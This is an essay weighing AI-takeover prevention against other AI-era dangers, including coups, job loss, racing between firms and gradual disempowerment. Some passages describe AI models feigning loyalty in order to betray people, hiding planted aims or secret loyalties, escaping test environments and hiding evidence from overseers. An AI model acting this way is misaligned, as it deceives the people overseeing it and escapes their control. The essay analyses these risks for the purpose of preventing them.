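The analysis so far concerns a small amount of extra effort. Dividing a whole budget is harder, because progress on one problem raises the value of progress on the others. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) solve a simple version of this problem, in which a decision-maker faces several independent catastrophes and tries to maximise the chance of surviving them all. That chance is the product of the individual survival probabilities. The same mathematics applies to S × F if we treat F as the chance of success on another problem.

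Each problem i has a baseline chance of survival, sᵢ, and an "addressability", aᵢ, which is how much each unit of money raises that chance. Spending vᵢ on it raises the chance to sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ. The total budget, T, is too small to eliminate any of the risks.

The allocation depends on the ratio sᵢ/aᵢ, which Elga and colleagues call "complacency" and write as cᵢ. A low ratio means that survival is unlikely or that money helps a lot. Each small amount spent on a problem raises the whole product in proportion to 1/(cᵢ + vᵢ), so the next dollar should go wherever cᵢ + vᵢ is lowest. Spending raises that number until it catches up with the next-lowest one, and after that the two problems share the money. If k problems end up with funding, each gets:

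vᵢ = T/k + (average complacency of the funded problems − cᵢ)

The remaining problems get nothing. The number k is the largest for which the formula gives a positive amount to each of the k problems with the lowest complacency.

Suppose people have a 40 percent chance of avoiding takeover and a 50 percent chance of success on another problem, and spending the whole budget on either one would raise its chance by 20 points. Dividing each chance by that gain gives complacencies of 0.4/0.2 = 2 for takeover and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the other problem, with an average of 2.25. Each problem gets half the budget plus the average complacency minus its own, so takeover gets 0.5 + (2.25 − 2) = 0.75 of the budget and the other problem gets 0.25. Both chances rise to 55 percent, and the chance of succeeding at both rises from 20 to 30.25 percent.

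The exact split hardly matters here, since spending everything on takeover and splitting the budget evenly would each give a 30 percent chance of succeeding at both. Tractability can matter much more. If the whole budget could raise the chance of avoiding takeover by only 10 points, takeover's complacency would be 4, and all the money should go to the other problem, even though takeover would still be the more likely way to fail. Spending it there would give a 28 percent chance of succeeding at both, compared with 25 percent if it all went to takeover.

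The rule can also support the takeover-first view. If the budget can raise either chance by 20 points, all of it should go to preventing takeover once the chance of avoiding takeover is 30 percent or lower. For someone who puts that chance at 10 percent, as Colbourn roughly does, preventing takeover should get everything if the whole budget would raise the chance by at least about 7 points. If the budget would raise it by less than about 3 points, all the money should go to the other problem. Between those figures, the two should share the budget. So someone who thinks takeover is 90 percent likely can justify spending everything on preventing it without being very optimistic that the money will help.

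### Do people divide it well?

Elga and colleagues tested whether people choose allocations like these without knowing the rule. They asked American participants to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk, and to divide $100 million among projects to prevent three independent disasters. Each participant saw six of 120 tasks. Each task gave the chance of each disaster and how much the full budget would reduce that chance. Across two experiments, 2,072 people passed a check that they were following the task.

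Participants divided the money too evenly among the three projects. Elga and colleagues measured how evenly the money was divided using entropy, which is zero if one project gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same amount. The participants' allocations averaged 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83.

The participants were fairly good at giving more to projects where money went further, but they gave too little weight to the baseline chance of survival. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the participants' choices and to the best allocations. The weight on addressability, or how far money went, was 2.39 for the participants and 2.98 for the best allocations. The weight on survival was 0.97 for the participants and 3.63 for the best allocations.

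The second experiment tested whether the wording was to blame by describing each project by how much it would raise the chance of survival. One version also gave the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which nearly tells people the answer. Neither version helped, and the factors seem to have confused people, since 59 percent of those who saw them failed the check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

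Giving some money to every serious problem feels prudent, and people do it even when it clearly lowers the chance of survival. Someone who thinks takeover is very likely could reasonably suspect that broad preparedness appeals to its supporters because of the same habit. The participants weren't policymakers, though, and experts might do better.

The mistake also matters less when the risks are small. In a forum discussion of the paper, Elga calculated that if people have a 90 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, reducing the larger risk by one percentage point is worth only 10 percent more than reducing the smaller one by the same amount. If the chance of surviving the larger risk is 80 percent, the difference is about 24 percent. At the takeover probabilities most researchers give, then, finding where money reduces risk the most is usually more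 important than finding which risk is biggest.

Participants in the experiment were also told that every dollar achieved as much as the last, which Elga and colleagues say is unrealistic in most cases. Diminishing returns favor spreading the money. Suppose people have a 10 percent chance of avoiding takeover and a 50 percent chance of solving another problem, and spending the whole budget on either would raise its chance by 20 percentage points. With constant returns, spending everything on preventing takeover gives a 15 percent chance of succeeding at both, while an even split gives 12 percent. But if the first half of the budget buys 15 of those 20 points, an even split gives 25 percent times 65 percent, or 16.25 percent, which is better than spending everything on takeover. So even when the chance of takeover is 90 percent, whether to spend everything on preventing it can depend on how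 quickly returns diminish.

### Other catastrophes make alignment work less valuable too

Supporters of broad preparedness can also reverse the mootness claim. A human takeover could undo alignment work, like the pandemic in the earlier example. Suppose it would leave the future as worthless as an AI takeover would.

If the two risks are independent, with probabilities t for AI takeover and h for human takeover, then S = (1 − t)(1 − h). Lowering t by a point is worth (1 − h)F, and lowering h by a point is worth (1 − t)F. If t is 20 percent and h is 10 percent, these values are 0.9F and 0.8F, so lowering the chance of AI takeover by a point is worth only an eighth more than lowering the chance of human takeover by a point. A 20 percent chance of AI takeover doesn't make work against dictatorship moot, just as a 10 percent chance of dictatorship doesn't make alignment research moot.

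The reply is weaker if dictatorship would be less bad. If the future under a dictator kept half its value, a 10 percent chance of dictatorship would make alignment work only 5 percent less valuable. The reply is also weaker if AI takeover is much more likely than human takeover, as the philosopher Toby Ord's point about combining risks shows. If two independent risks are 90 and 10 percent likely, the chance of surviving both is 9 percent. Removing the larger risk raises that chance by 81 percentage points, to 90 percent, while removing the smaller one raises it by only one point, to 10 percent. If the smaller risk were the only one, removing it would add 10 points.

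In *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in *A critique of The Precipice*, Ord suggests funding each risk in proportion to its contribution to total risk when the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. If a risk's contribution is the amount by which total risk would fall without it, a 90 percent risk alongside a 10 percent one should get almost 99 percent of the money. With a 20 percent chance of AI takeover and a 10 percent chance of human takeover, preventing AI takeover would get about 69 percent. The rule therefore comes very close to the takeover-first view when the odds of AI takeover are high, but supports a mixed portfolio when they are moderate. The critique faults Ord for making hardly any effort to estimate tractability, even though he considers it important.

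### What if the danger never ends?

The model assumes that humanity will survive if it gets through this century. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that people often overvalue work on one risk because they ignore the others, which may last as long as humanity does.

Thorstad's example is an estimate of the value of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1 percent. The estimate assumed that, without a biological extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. In one version, the spending saved a year of life for every $18 to $50. When Thorstad added the other extinction risks, the cost per year of life hardly changed if total risk was 1 percent a century. It rose to between $7,100 and $20,000 if total risk was 20 percent a century, because people who escaped the pandemic would probably die out from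 something else fairly soon.

That is a 400-fold increase, whereas a single 20 percent chance of takeover makes other work only a fifth less valuable. The effects differ because Thorstad's risk recurs every century. At 20 percent a century, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average.

A danger that stayed the same every century would also reduce the value of preventing takeover. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad models a world where every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. Lowering it by a fixed number of percentage points is worth a hundred times less if every century's risk is 20 percent than if it's 0.2 percent, because there's less of a future to save. So high risk on its own doesn't make risk reduction more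 valuable.

The risk could drop suddenly if the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. He doubts it, but people who worry about AI takeover often expect something like it, with a dangerous period while people build superintelligence and long-lasting safety if they succeed. Even without a sudden drop, the long-run risk could be much lower than 20 percent a century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that it might be well below 0.1 percent a year (about 10 percent a century).

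If the future is long and safe, preventing takeover is extremely valuable, but so is work on flourishing, because any lasting improvement would benefit everyone who lived in that future. Someone who uses the time of perils hypothesis to explain why takeover matters so much therefore can't also use it to show that the quality of the future matters much less.

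## Which dangers arrive before a misaligned superintelligence could take over?

The argument that takeover makes other risks moot starts from the premise that most of them will arise only after superintelligence exists. The order matters because a takeover can only prevent benefits that would have come after it. Suppose a policy would do 100 units of good over the next five years and another 100 units later, and there is a 90 percent chance that AI takes over in five years and destroys everything of value. The policy is then worth 100 + 10 = 110 units. If all 200 units came later, it would be worth only 20. The survival and flourishing model treats every benefit as if it came late, which is reasonable for a future that might last millions of years but misleading for a policy that mostly helps people now.

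An early danger can also persist until superintelligence arrives. If a dictator seizes a country with the help of fairly weak AI and still rules it by then, nobody else there will get to decide how to use the superintelligence.

### Seizing power is easier with human help

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that human takeover would probably come before AI takeover. An AI acting alone would have to get weapons, money and legal authority by stealth, whereas a president or general using AI would already have them. A system too weak to seize a country alone might therefore succeed with a willing human's help, so AI should reach the level needed for human takeover first. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people might be unable to use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the new rulers would control it.

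People who doubt that AI could take over by force have even more reason to expect other dangers to arrive first. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) worries about AI agents that escape their test environments and hack companies, but doubts that they are early signs of rogue AI overthrowing governments. In one scenario Steckler disputes, rogue agents gain control of an AI company and its future models, governments and armies come to depend on those models, and the agents then seize power. But once an army depends on the models, a person who secretly controls them could also stage a coup.

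The ordering argument is about how capable AI has to be, though, not when anyone will act. If AI good enough to help a general seize power arrives in January, and AI that could take over on its own arrives in June, a general who needs a year to automate the army will be too late. An intelligence explosion could make the gap that short.

A misaligned AI could also get human help by pretending to be loyal. It could encourage the general's plan, help carry it out, and then get rid of the general. AI takeover would then need little more capability than human takeover, and the ordering argument would be much weaker. The argument still holds if AI at that level can't plan such a betrayal, or if people monitor the AI well enough to notice.

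### How AI could help with a coup

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and a coup anywhere usually needs many people to go along with it. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways AI could remove that need.

The simplest of these dangers is that a government could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse illegal orders, with machines trained to obey the head of state rather than the law. The machines wouldn't have to be smarter than people. There would just have to be enough of them to do the same work reliably.

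Plotters could stage a coup with an army that is only partly automated. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the plotters persuaded other forces to stay out. So this kind of coup could happen well before anyone builds superintelligence, and its timing depends largely on how fast governments buy the machines. Armies have good reasons to buy them cautiously, but a war or an arms race could make them hurry.

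An AI model could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve all its users normally. An executive might have a company's AI build this loyalty into its next model, and have each new model do the same, until armies and ministries were using AI that answered to the executive. Researchers have already trained models that hide an aim until they have a chance to act on it. But it's much harder to create a loyalty that covers every situation, survives several generations of models and passes other people's tests. The executive would probably need AI that could do most AI research, because human researchers might reveal the plan.

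AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional scenario built on this idea. The CEO plants the loyalty using AI that does most of the company's research but isn't yet superintelligent, and gains control of the country only later, through its superintelligent successors. If a real coup went this way, the best time to prevent it would be before superintelligence.

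The scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the aims they choose, but that nobody can confidently check them. AI Futures Project admits that these assumptions are in tension, because it's hard to give an AI the right aims without being able to check them. It also thinks a sufficiently concerned government could stop executives from carrying out this scenario, and that doing so would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. Governments could start by making companies disclose more about their work.

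Other coups would depend on a gap in ability between the plotters and everyone else. If only a few people could use AI that surpassed the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, they might hack into an automated army or secretly build one. Hacking an army would require excellent AI and an army that is already heavily automated. Overpowering a country through strategy and persuasion would probably require something close to superintelligence. By then a misaligned system might be able to take over too, so this kind of coup does little to show that other dangers would arrive first. Such a coup would be harder if several companies had equally good AI, since each could help expose or resist a plot by another.

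Some of this gap already exists. Mills's sources described unreleased models far more capable than anything Anthropic or OpenAI had made public, and said staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Restricting models this way could keep a dangerous one away from hackers and terrorists, but it would also leave the most capable AI in the hands of a few executives and their staff.

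In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment. The figure is rough, since it combines gut estimates with a simple model that also relies on gut estimates. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve just a company's leader add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and can stop it.

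Members of the AI Futures Project give estimates of 2 to 20 percent for the chance that a CEO will use AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. They think this is less likely if alignment is so hard that governments have to coordinate a slowdown, because officials would then watch the companies closely.

These estimates set misaligned takeover aside, so they can't show which danger comes first, but they do suggest that a lot of danger would remain without it. If superintelligence arrives and people have an 80 percent chance of solving alignment, nonplus's figure implies about an 18 percent chance that they solve it and still end up under such a small group.

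### Would the ruler lose power to the next AI?

A supporter of the mootness claim could accept all this and reply that the new ruler wouldn't last. Someone who used weak AI to seize a country would probably still want stronger AI, if only to keep up with foreign rivals. If the stronger AI was misaligned, it would take over from a dictator as easily as from an elected government, so the coup would make no difference in the long run.

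The reply works if the dictator goes on to build a misaligned superintelligence and an elected government would have done the same. It fails if the dictator stops at AI that is good enough to keep control but too weak to take over. Dictators have a motive to stop there, since they have more to lose than most people from a machine that might replace them. But a close race with another country could push them to go further. The reply also fails if alignment works, because superintelligence could then keep the dictator in power. A coup could also raise or lower the chance of AI takeover.

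Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a coup that uses fairly weak AI, and a 60 percent chance that anyone who seized power this way would later lose it to misaligned AI. If nothing else would remove the ruler, the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 4 percent. The risk of a later AI takeover makes the coup much less important in the long run, but a 4 percent chance of permanent dictatorship is still worth a lot of effort to reduce.

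80,000 Hours gives several reasons to think that such a regime could last. If machines did all the work and all the fighting, strikes and uprisings would achieve little. AI could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. A regime that ruled the whole world would also have no foreign enemies. The regime might not be brutal, since rulers who felt completely safe would have less reason to torture dissidents. AI could also make everyone rich, but only if the rulers allowed it, and nobody could force them to.

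The danger of losing power to AI might also prevent some coups. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI loyal to a CEO and an AI using the CEO would look basically the same from the outside. Ambitious people who can't tell the difference may decide not to attempt a coup. But the danger only deters people who take misalignment seriously, and those who don't may be more reckless in other ways too.

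### Lost jobs and lost years

Economic disruption can arrive before superintelligence, and even before AI that could help with a coup. A company can replace a bookkeeper with AI that is far too weak to seize power. Amodei forecasts that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

When a company replaces workers with AI, money that would have paid them goes to the owners of the company, the software and the computers. If workers' share of national income fell from half, roughly what it is in the United States, to 40 percent, their total pay would fall unless the economy grew by at least 25 percent. If it grew by exactly that much, their total pay would stay the same, while income from property and profits would rise by half. Governments could tax some of the gain and share it out. If they don't, most people may see little of it, because ownership of capital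 and land is much more unequal than income.

A later takeover wouldn't cancel the harm to people who lost their jobs. Someone who loses a job in 2027, then loses a home, and dies in a takeover in 2032 has still spent five years in hardship. Those years matter no less for being the person's last. Doctors treat dying patients' pain even though it will soon end. So a takeover would make moot only the harms that would have come after it.

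How much these harms weigh against takeover depends on whose lives count and how far ahead we look. If the future could contain trillions of people, even a terrible ten-year depression would affect a tiny part of it, provided it did no lasting damage. But most people care especially about those who are alive now, and expect their governments to do the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse often have the long run in mind, but their definition of a grand challenge also applies for someone who values only the next few decades. For that person, it includes any development that significantly changes how well those decades are likely to go.

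Even someone who cares only about people alive today might put takeover first. Suppose a takeover would kill all 8 billion of them, who would otherwise live another 40 years on average. That is 320 billion years of life, so lowering the chance of takeover by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 32 million years in expectation. Now suppose a jobs programme would spare 10 million people five years of hardship each. If hardship makes a year of life a fifth less valuable, the programme is worth 10 million years of life, about a third as much as the reduction in risk. The programme would still be the better choice if it cost less than about a third as much, but nobody knows what it costs to lower the chance of takeover by that amount.

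Some economic harm could become permanent. People who lose their jobs in a recession can usually find work when the economy recovers, but only because employers still need people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have stayed aligned with human interests only because they couldn't thrive without human participation. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated. If it gets most of its money from AI companies instead, that reason largely disappears. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, making it harder to pass laws that protect jobs.

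Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose their influence as AI gradually replaces them in work, government and culture, even if no AI ever plans to seize power. The early stages of this loss could come long before AI is capable of takeover. But people would lose all their bargaining power only if AI could do almost everything they do, and by then a misaligned system might already be able to take over.

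Very fast growth could also turn a small economic lead into a permanent one. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the richer one stays ahead by the same proportion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which growth keeps speeding up, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²). If one economy is one unit of time ahead of another on this curve, the ratio of their sizes is:

e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

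The leader is about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2. A lead like that could let one country or company ignore everyone else. But growth probably wouldn't speed up this much until AI and robots could do most research and factory work, so this danger would come fairly late in an intelligence explosion.

### Weapons and public reasoning

Some new weapons would need much less capable AI than others. An AI would need expert knowledge of biology to help a terrorist make a pathogen, but it wouldn't need to be able to run a country. The terrorist would still need a laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that without substantial preparation, such as stockpiles of protective suits, a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth. Swarms of tiny armed drones would depend more on cheap manufacturing than on very intelligent AI, and they currently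 cost much less to build and operate than to defend against.

Other weapons would probably come later. Countries would need a far larger industrial base before they could greatly expand their nuclear arsenals. Machines that build objects atom by atom could also make new weapons, but MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing for this technology now because they expect it to arrive late.

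Even a weapon that killed a large share of humanity might not change the long-run future. The Black Death killed between a third and half of everyone in Europe, and Europe recovered. The harm from an engineered pandemic would be permanent in the way a takeover would be only if it killed everyone or left the survivors unable to rebuild.

AI could also cause mass deaths without anyone intending them. Steckler argues that poorly controlled AI, especially in military settings, already poses large-scale threats well short of a takeover. The sceptic overlooks this possibility by assuming that misaligned AI will take over. A misaligned AI that controls a few missiles could start a war even if it is too weak to win it.

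AI can already influence what people believe. In one experiment, brief conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. AI can probably talk people into false beliefs too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve reasoning overall, but they think AI that can disrupt public debate may well arrive before AI that can help society manage the disruption.

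The damage from false beliefs is usually temporary because people can often correct them later. But false beliefs could have permanent effects if they stopped people from noticing a coup in time to resist it. 80,000 Hours thinks that interfering with what people know probably wouldn't create an extreme concentration of power by itself, but could help someone already gaining power in other ways.

The table compares the main dangers. The timings assume that AI improves gradually enough for people to use each new ability before the next one arrives.

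| Danger | AI it needs | Would it come before AI could take over? | Could it become permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup with automated forces | Reliable AI soldiers and officials, in large numbers | Probably, if armies automate early | Yes |
| Coup through secret loyalties | AI that can do most AI research | The loyalties might; the coup itself might not | Yes |
| Coup through exclusive access | AI better than top experts at hacking, strategy or weapons design | Possibly, but perhaps not by much | Yes |
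| Job losses and lower pay | AI that does ordinary office work cheaply | Yes | Usually not, while employers still need people |
| Loss of nearly all workers' bargaining power | AI and robots that can do almost every job | Unclear | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | AI with expert knowledge of biology | Probably | Only if humanity can't recover |
| Damage to public reasoning | Persuasive chatbots, which already exist | Yes | Mainly by helping someone seize lasting power |

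## Do the other problems change the chance of takeover itself?

Early dangers can do harm that a later takeover wouldn't cancel. Some may also help cause a takeover, and any that do matter even to someone who thinks takeover is the only risk that counts. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI companies get into an all-out race, and that takeover is 30 percent likely if they do and 10 percent likely if they don't. The overall chance of takeover is then 20 percent. A treaty that lowered the chance of a race from 50 to 40 percent would lower the chance of takeover to 18 percent.

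The benefit depends on how much the race raises the chance of takeover. Someone who puts that chance at 95 percent with a race and 94 percent without one should expect the same treaty to lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point. To show that fixing even a serious problem would make takeover less likely, one has to identify a path from the problem to takeover and give a reason to think the fix would block it.

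### Rivalry makes caution expensive

Suppose a company's newest model behaves strangely in tests, and the safety team wants three months to find out why. In that time a rival could release a better model and take customers, staff and investors. The executives may also think that the rival is more careless, and that falling behind would therefore make the world less safe, so they give the team three weeks. The rival's executives reason the same way about them, and both companies release models that nobody properly understands.

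Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. Suppose there are two companies, and each delay costs the company that delays $10 billion but makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $6 billion to each company. A company that delays alone loses $4 billion. If both delay, each gains $2 billion, but either could gain $6 billion by letting the other delay alone.

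The trap disappears if executives take the danger seriously enough. If each company valued a delay at $12 billion, both would delay regardless of what the other did. Companies therefore race only if they have some doubt about the danger, or believe that somebody else would go ahead anyway and make the delay useless.

Companies do sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage to be cautious. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. These pauses are short, though, and according to Mowshowitz's summary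 in *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the company will hold back further scaling when it has to but can't manage the problem alone.

Dario Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and he accepts that the tactic works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up everyone else.

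Rivalry between countries makes it harder to curb competition between companies. A law could bind every American company at once, but Donald Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). Even Amodei, who wants AI to slow down, opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

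In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments have to lay the groundwork early, or they will either fail to coordinate or do it in much worse ways. The letter is strong evidence that many people inside the companies doubt that competition will leave enough time. It is weaker evidence that rivalry will lead to takeover, because the signers asked for the ability to slow down but didn't say that anyone needed to use it yet.

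### Distrust weakens the response to warnings

A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies. For an incident like this to make later AI safer, the company has to disclose it, people have to believe the company's account, officials have to agree on a remedy, and lawmakers have to act before newer models make the remedy obsolete. AI that produces convincing falsehoods could make people less likely to believe such an account, because after a dozen fake incidents they might dismiss a real one.

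Ordinary distrust can do the same damage. At the end of November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry has shaped for its own benefit.

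Sacks argues, according to VandeHei and Allen, that the fixed costs of complying with regulation weigh most on small companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but all the revenue of a startup that takes in $20 million. He adds that the rules suit companies with a single family of models and don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Lawmakers could meet much of this objection by covering only the most capable models, but that would leave out small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards, which also worry safety advocates.

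Earlier in the autumn, Dave Karpf had also raised the historian's question of who benefits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he objected to letting the AI industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Sacks could be right about who would profit while Amodei is right about the danger. But most people can't judge the technical claims, so they have to decide whom to trust, and many of the best-informed people work for companies with billions of dollars at stake. Evaluators whose income didn't depend on the answer would help. Someone who cares only about takeover therefore has a reason to support some work on public reasoning.

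### Dependence makes it costly to stop

A firm that replaces its accountants with AI can easily switch back to people in the first year. After ten years, the accountants have retired or changed careers, universities train fewer new ones, and the firm's other software relies on the AI's output. If researchers then discover that the model hides its aims, switching it off would also stop the payroll. Hospitals, ports and power grids could end up in the same position, and a government might accept the uncertain harm of leaving a suspect system running to avoid the certain harm of shutting it down.

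Suppose a takeover would be as bad as losing ten years of national output, and that switching off suspect systems would cost 1 percent of one year's output. Switching them off is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a takeover. If dependence on those systems raises the cost to 30 percent of a year's output, the chance has to be above 3 percent. Officials would then need much better evidence before acting, and a deceptive AI would be trying to hide that evidence.

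Investors already have a lot to lose from a slowdown. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that tech stocks fell after the US midterm elections in November 2026 because investors feared the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres.

But the same elections suggest that economic disruption can also lower the chance of takeover, by making voters demand rules. Voters passed more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Shakeel Hashim judges that AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. That anxiety includes fears of mass unemployment, which *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for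 AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists alongside extinction and cyberattacks.

Hashim now expects Congress to pass tough safety standards early in 2027 that would require the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though Trump would have to sign the bill. If it becomes law, people who were mainly worried about their jobs or a building site near their homes will have helped to pass a law meant to prevent people from losing control of AI.

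This makes it uncertain whether the other problems raise or lower the chance of takeover. A programme that protected workers very well might remove some of the pressure for safety rules. Public anger can also lead to policies that don't address takeover. Irwin and colleagues think Democrats will need AI policies that change how voters feel in their daily lives, and a test for deceptive models wouldn't do that. Restrictions on data centres could slow AI down, but they could also move construction to places with weaker oversight.

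### Concentrated control removes outside checks

The public knows about hidden reasoning in unreleased models partly because people close to the companies talked to a reporter. Rival companies, courts, auditors and customers can also expose problems that a developer would rather ignore. A ruler who controlled all advanced AI could silence these people, and might then learn about the AI mainly from the AI itself and from subordinates afraid to bring bad news. A misaligned system would then need to deceive only a handful of people. If the ruler had automated the army to seize power, the system might also already be running weapons that it would otherwise have had to capture.

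On the other hand, a ruler without rivals could spend years testing each model. Concentrated control would lower the chance of takeover in that case, if the ruler understood the danger. Rulers who punish people for bad news are less likely to understand it.

### Losing control without a seizure of power

Unlike the paths so far, the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require a misaligned AI to act against people. They argue that people keep institutions serving human interests through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also simply by doing the work in them. This second influence is easy to overlook because no institution has ever run without human labour.

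Companies that replace both workers and managers with AI can undercut those that don't. As wages disappear, people account for less of all spending. If their share falls from 70 percent to 5 percent, a company that ignores them loses only 5 percent of its market. More land and energy go to AI-run businesses, and people find both harder to afford.

States change in a similar way once they no longer need citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. Elections might continue, but officials would depend on AI to draft, enforce and explain laws, so voters would find it harder to know what they were choosing.

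Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. People now write most stories, arguments and jokes and pass on the ones they like, so it is somewhat harder for ideas to spread if they badly harm the people who hold them. If AI produces and recommends most culture, and people spend much of their social time with AI, ideas could spread because they exploit human weaknesses or suit other AI systems.

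These changes make each other harder to reverse. The AI companies' political influence could keep their taxes low, and AI-made culture could persuade voters that this was fair. A country that insisted on human managers could fall behind its neighbours. Eventually people might be unable to get even food and shelter. Aligning each AI with its owner wouldn't prevent this, and Kulveit and colleagues think that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

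*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a shorter version of the argument, identifies the main cause as machines becoming more competitive than people in almost everything society needs, including decision-making and companionship. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats disempowerment as the default outcome even if AI reliably does what its users want, because they would choose to keep giving it more power.

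Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test, since their governments rely less on their citizens' work. Many of them are autocracies. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive if people build them first. The comparison is limited because Norwegians still run Norway's ministries, police and hospitals.

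One objection is that some people would keep their power. If AI is aligned with its owners, then shareholders, board members and officials can ask it whether they are losing control and what to do about it. On this view, the more likely result is rule by a small group, or an ordinary takeover if the AI turns out to be misaligned. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI will mostly serve companies and states, which can grow and survive without serving any particular person. An executive who put human influence ahead of profit might lose the job. Even if the objection is right, it gives little reassurance to people who own no shares and hold no office.

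Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so their society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the past, people who disliked a technology have organised against it. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers who think a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before the AI exists.

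The votes against data centres support Jedlička's criticism, since they are organised opposition at an early stage. But voters and workers have leverage now because the economy and the state still need them. His criticism shows that gradual disempowerment isn't inevitable, but people may not resist strongly enough while they can. Resistance could also backfire, for example by starting a violent conflict in which both sides give AI control of more weapons.

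### Is this takeover or economic disruption?

Under the definitions used here, AI takeover requires misaligned AI. Gradual disempowerment involves very little misalignment at first. A company tells its AI to cut costs, and the AI does so. Users get what they asked for, and the harm comes from the combined effect of everyone's choices. At this stage the problem is economic disruption. By the end, AI systems might control nearly all resources and use them in ways that their nominal owners would reject but couldn't stop. That would be AI takeover, although no one could say exactly when it happened.

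A supporter of the takeover-first view could count the whole process as takeover or not. If it counts, the mootness claim still holds, but preventing takeover then includes a large part of broad preparedness, such as deciding how to tax AI companies and which government jobs to reserve for people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a version of this path in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford to survive, and concludes that much of the prevention would consist of managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs.

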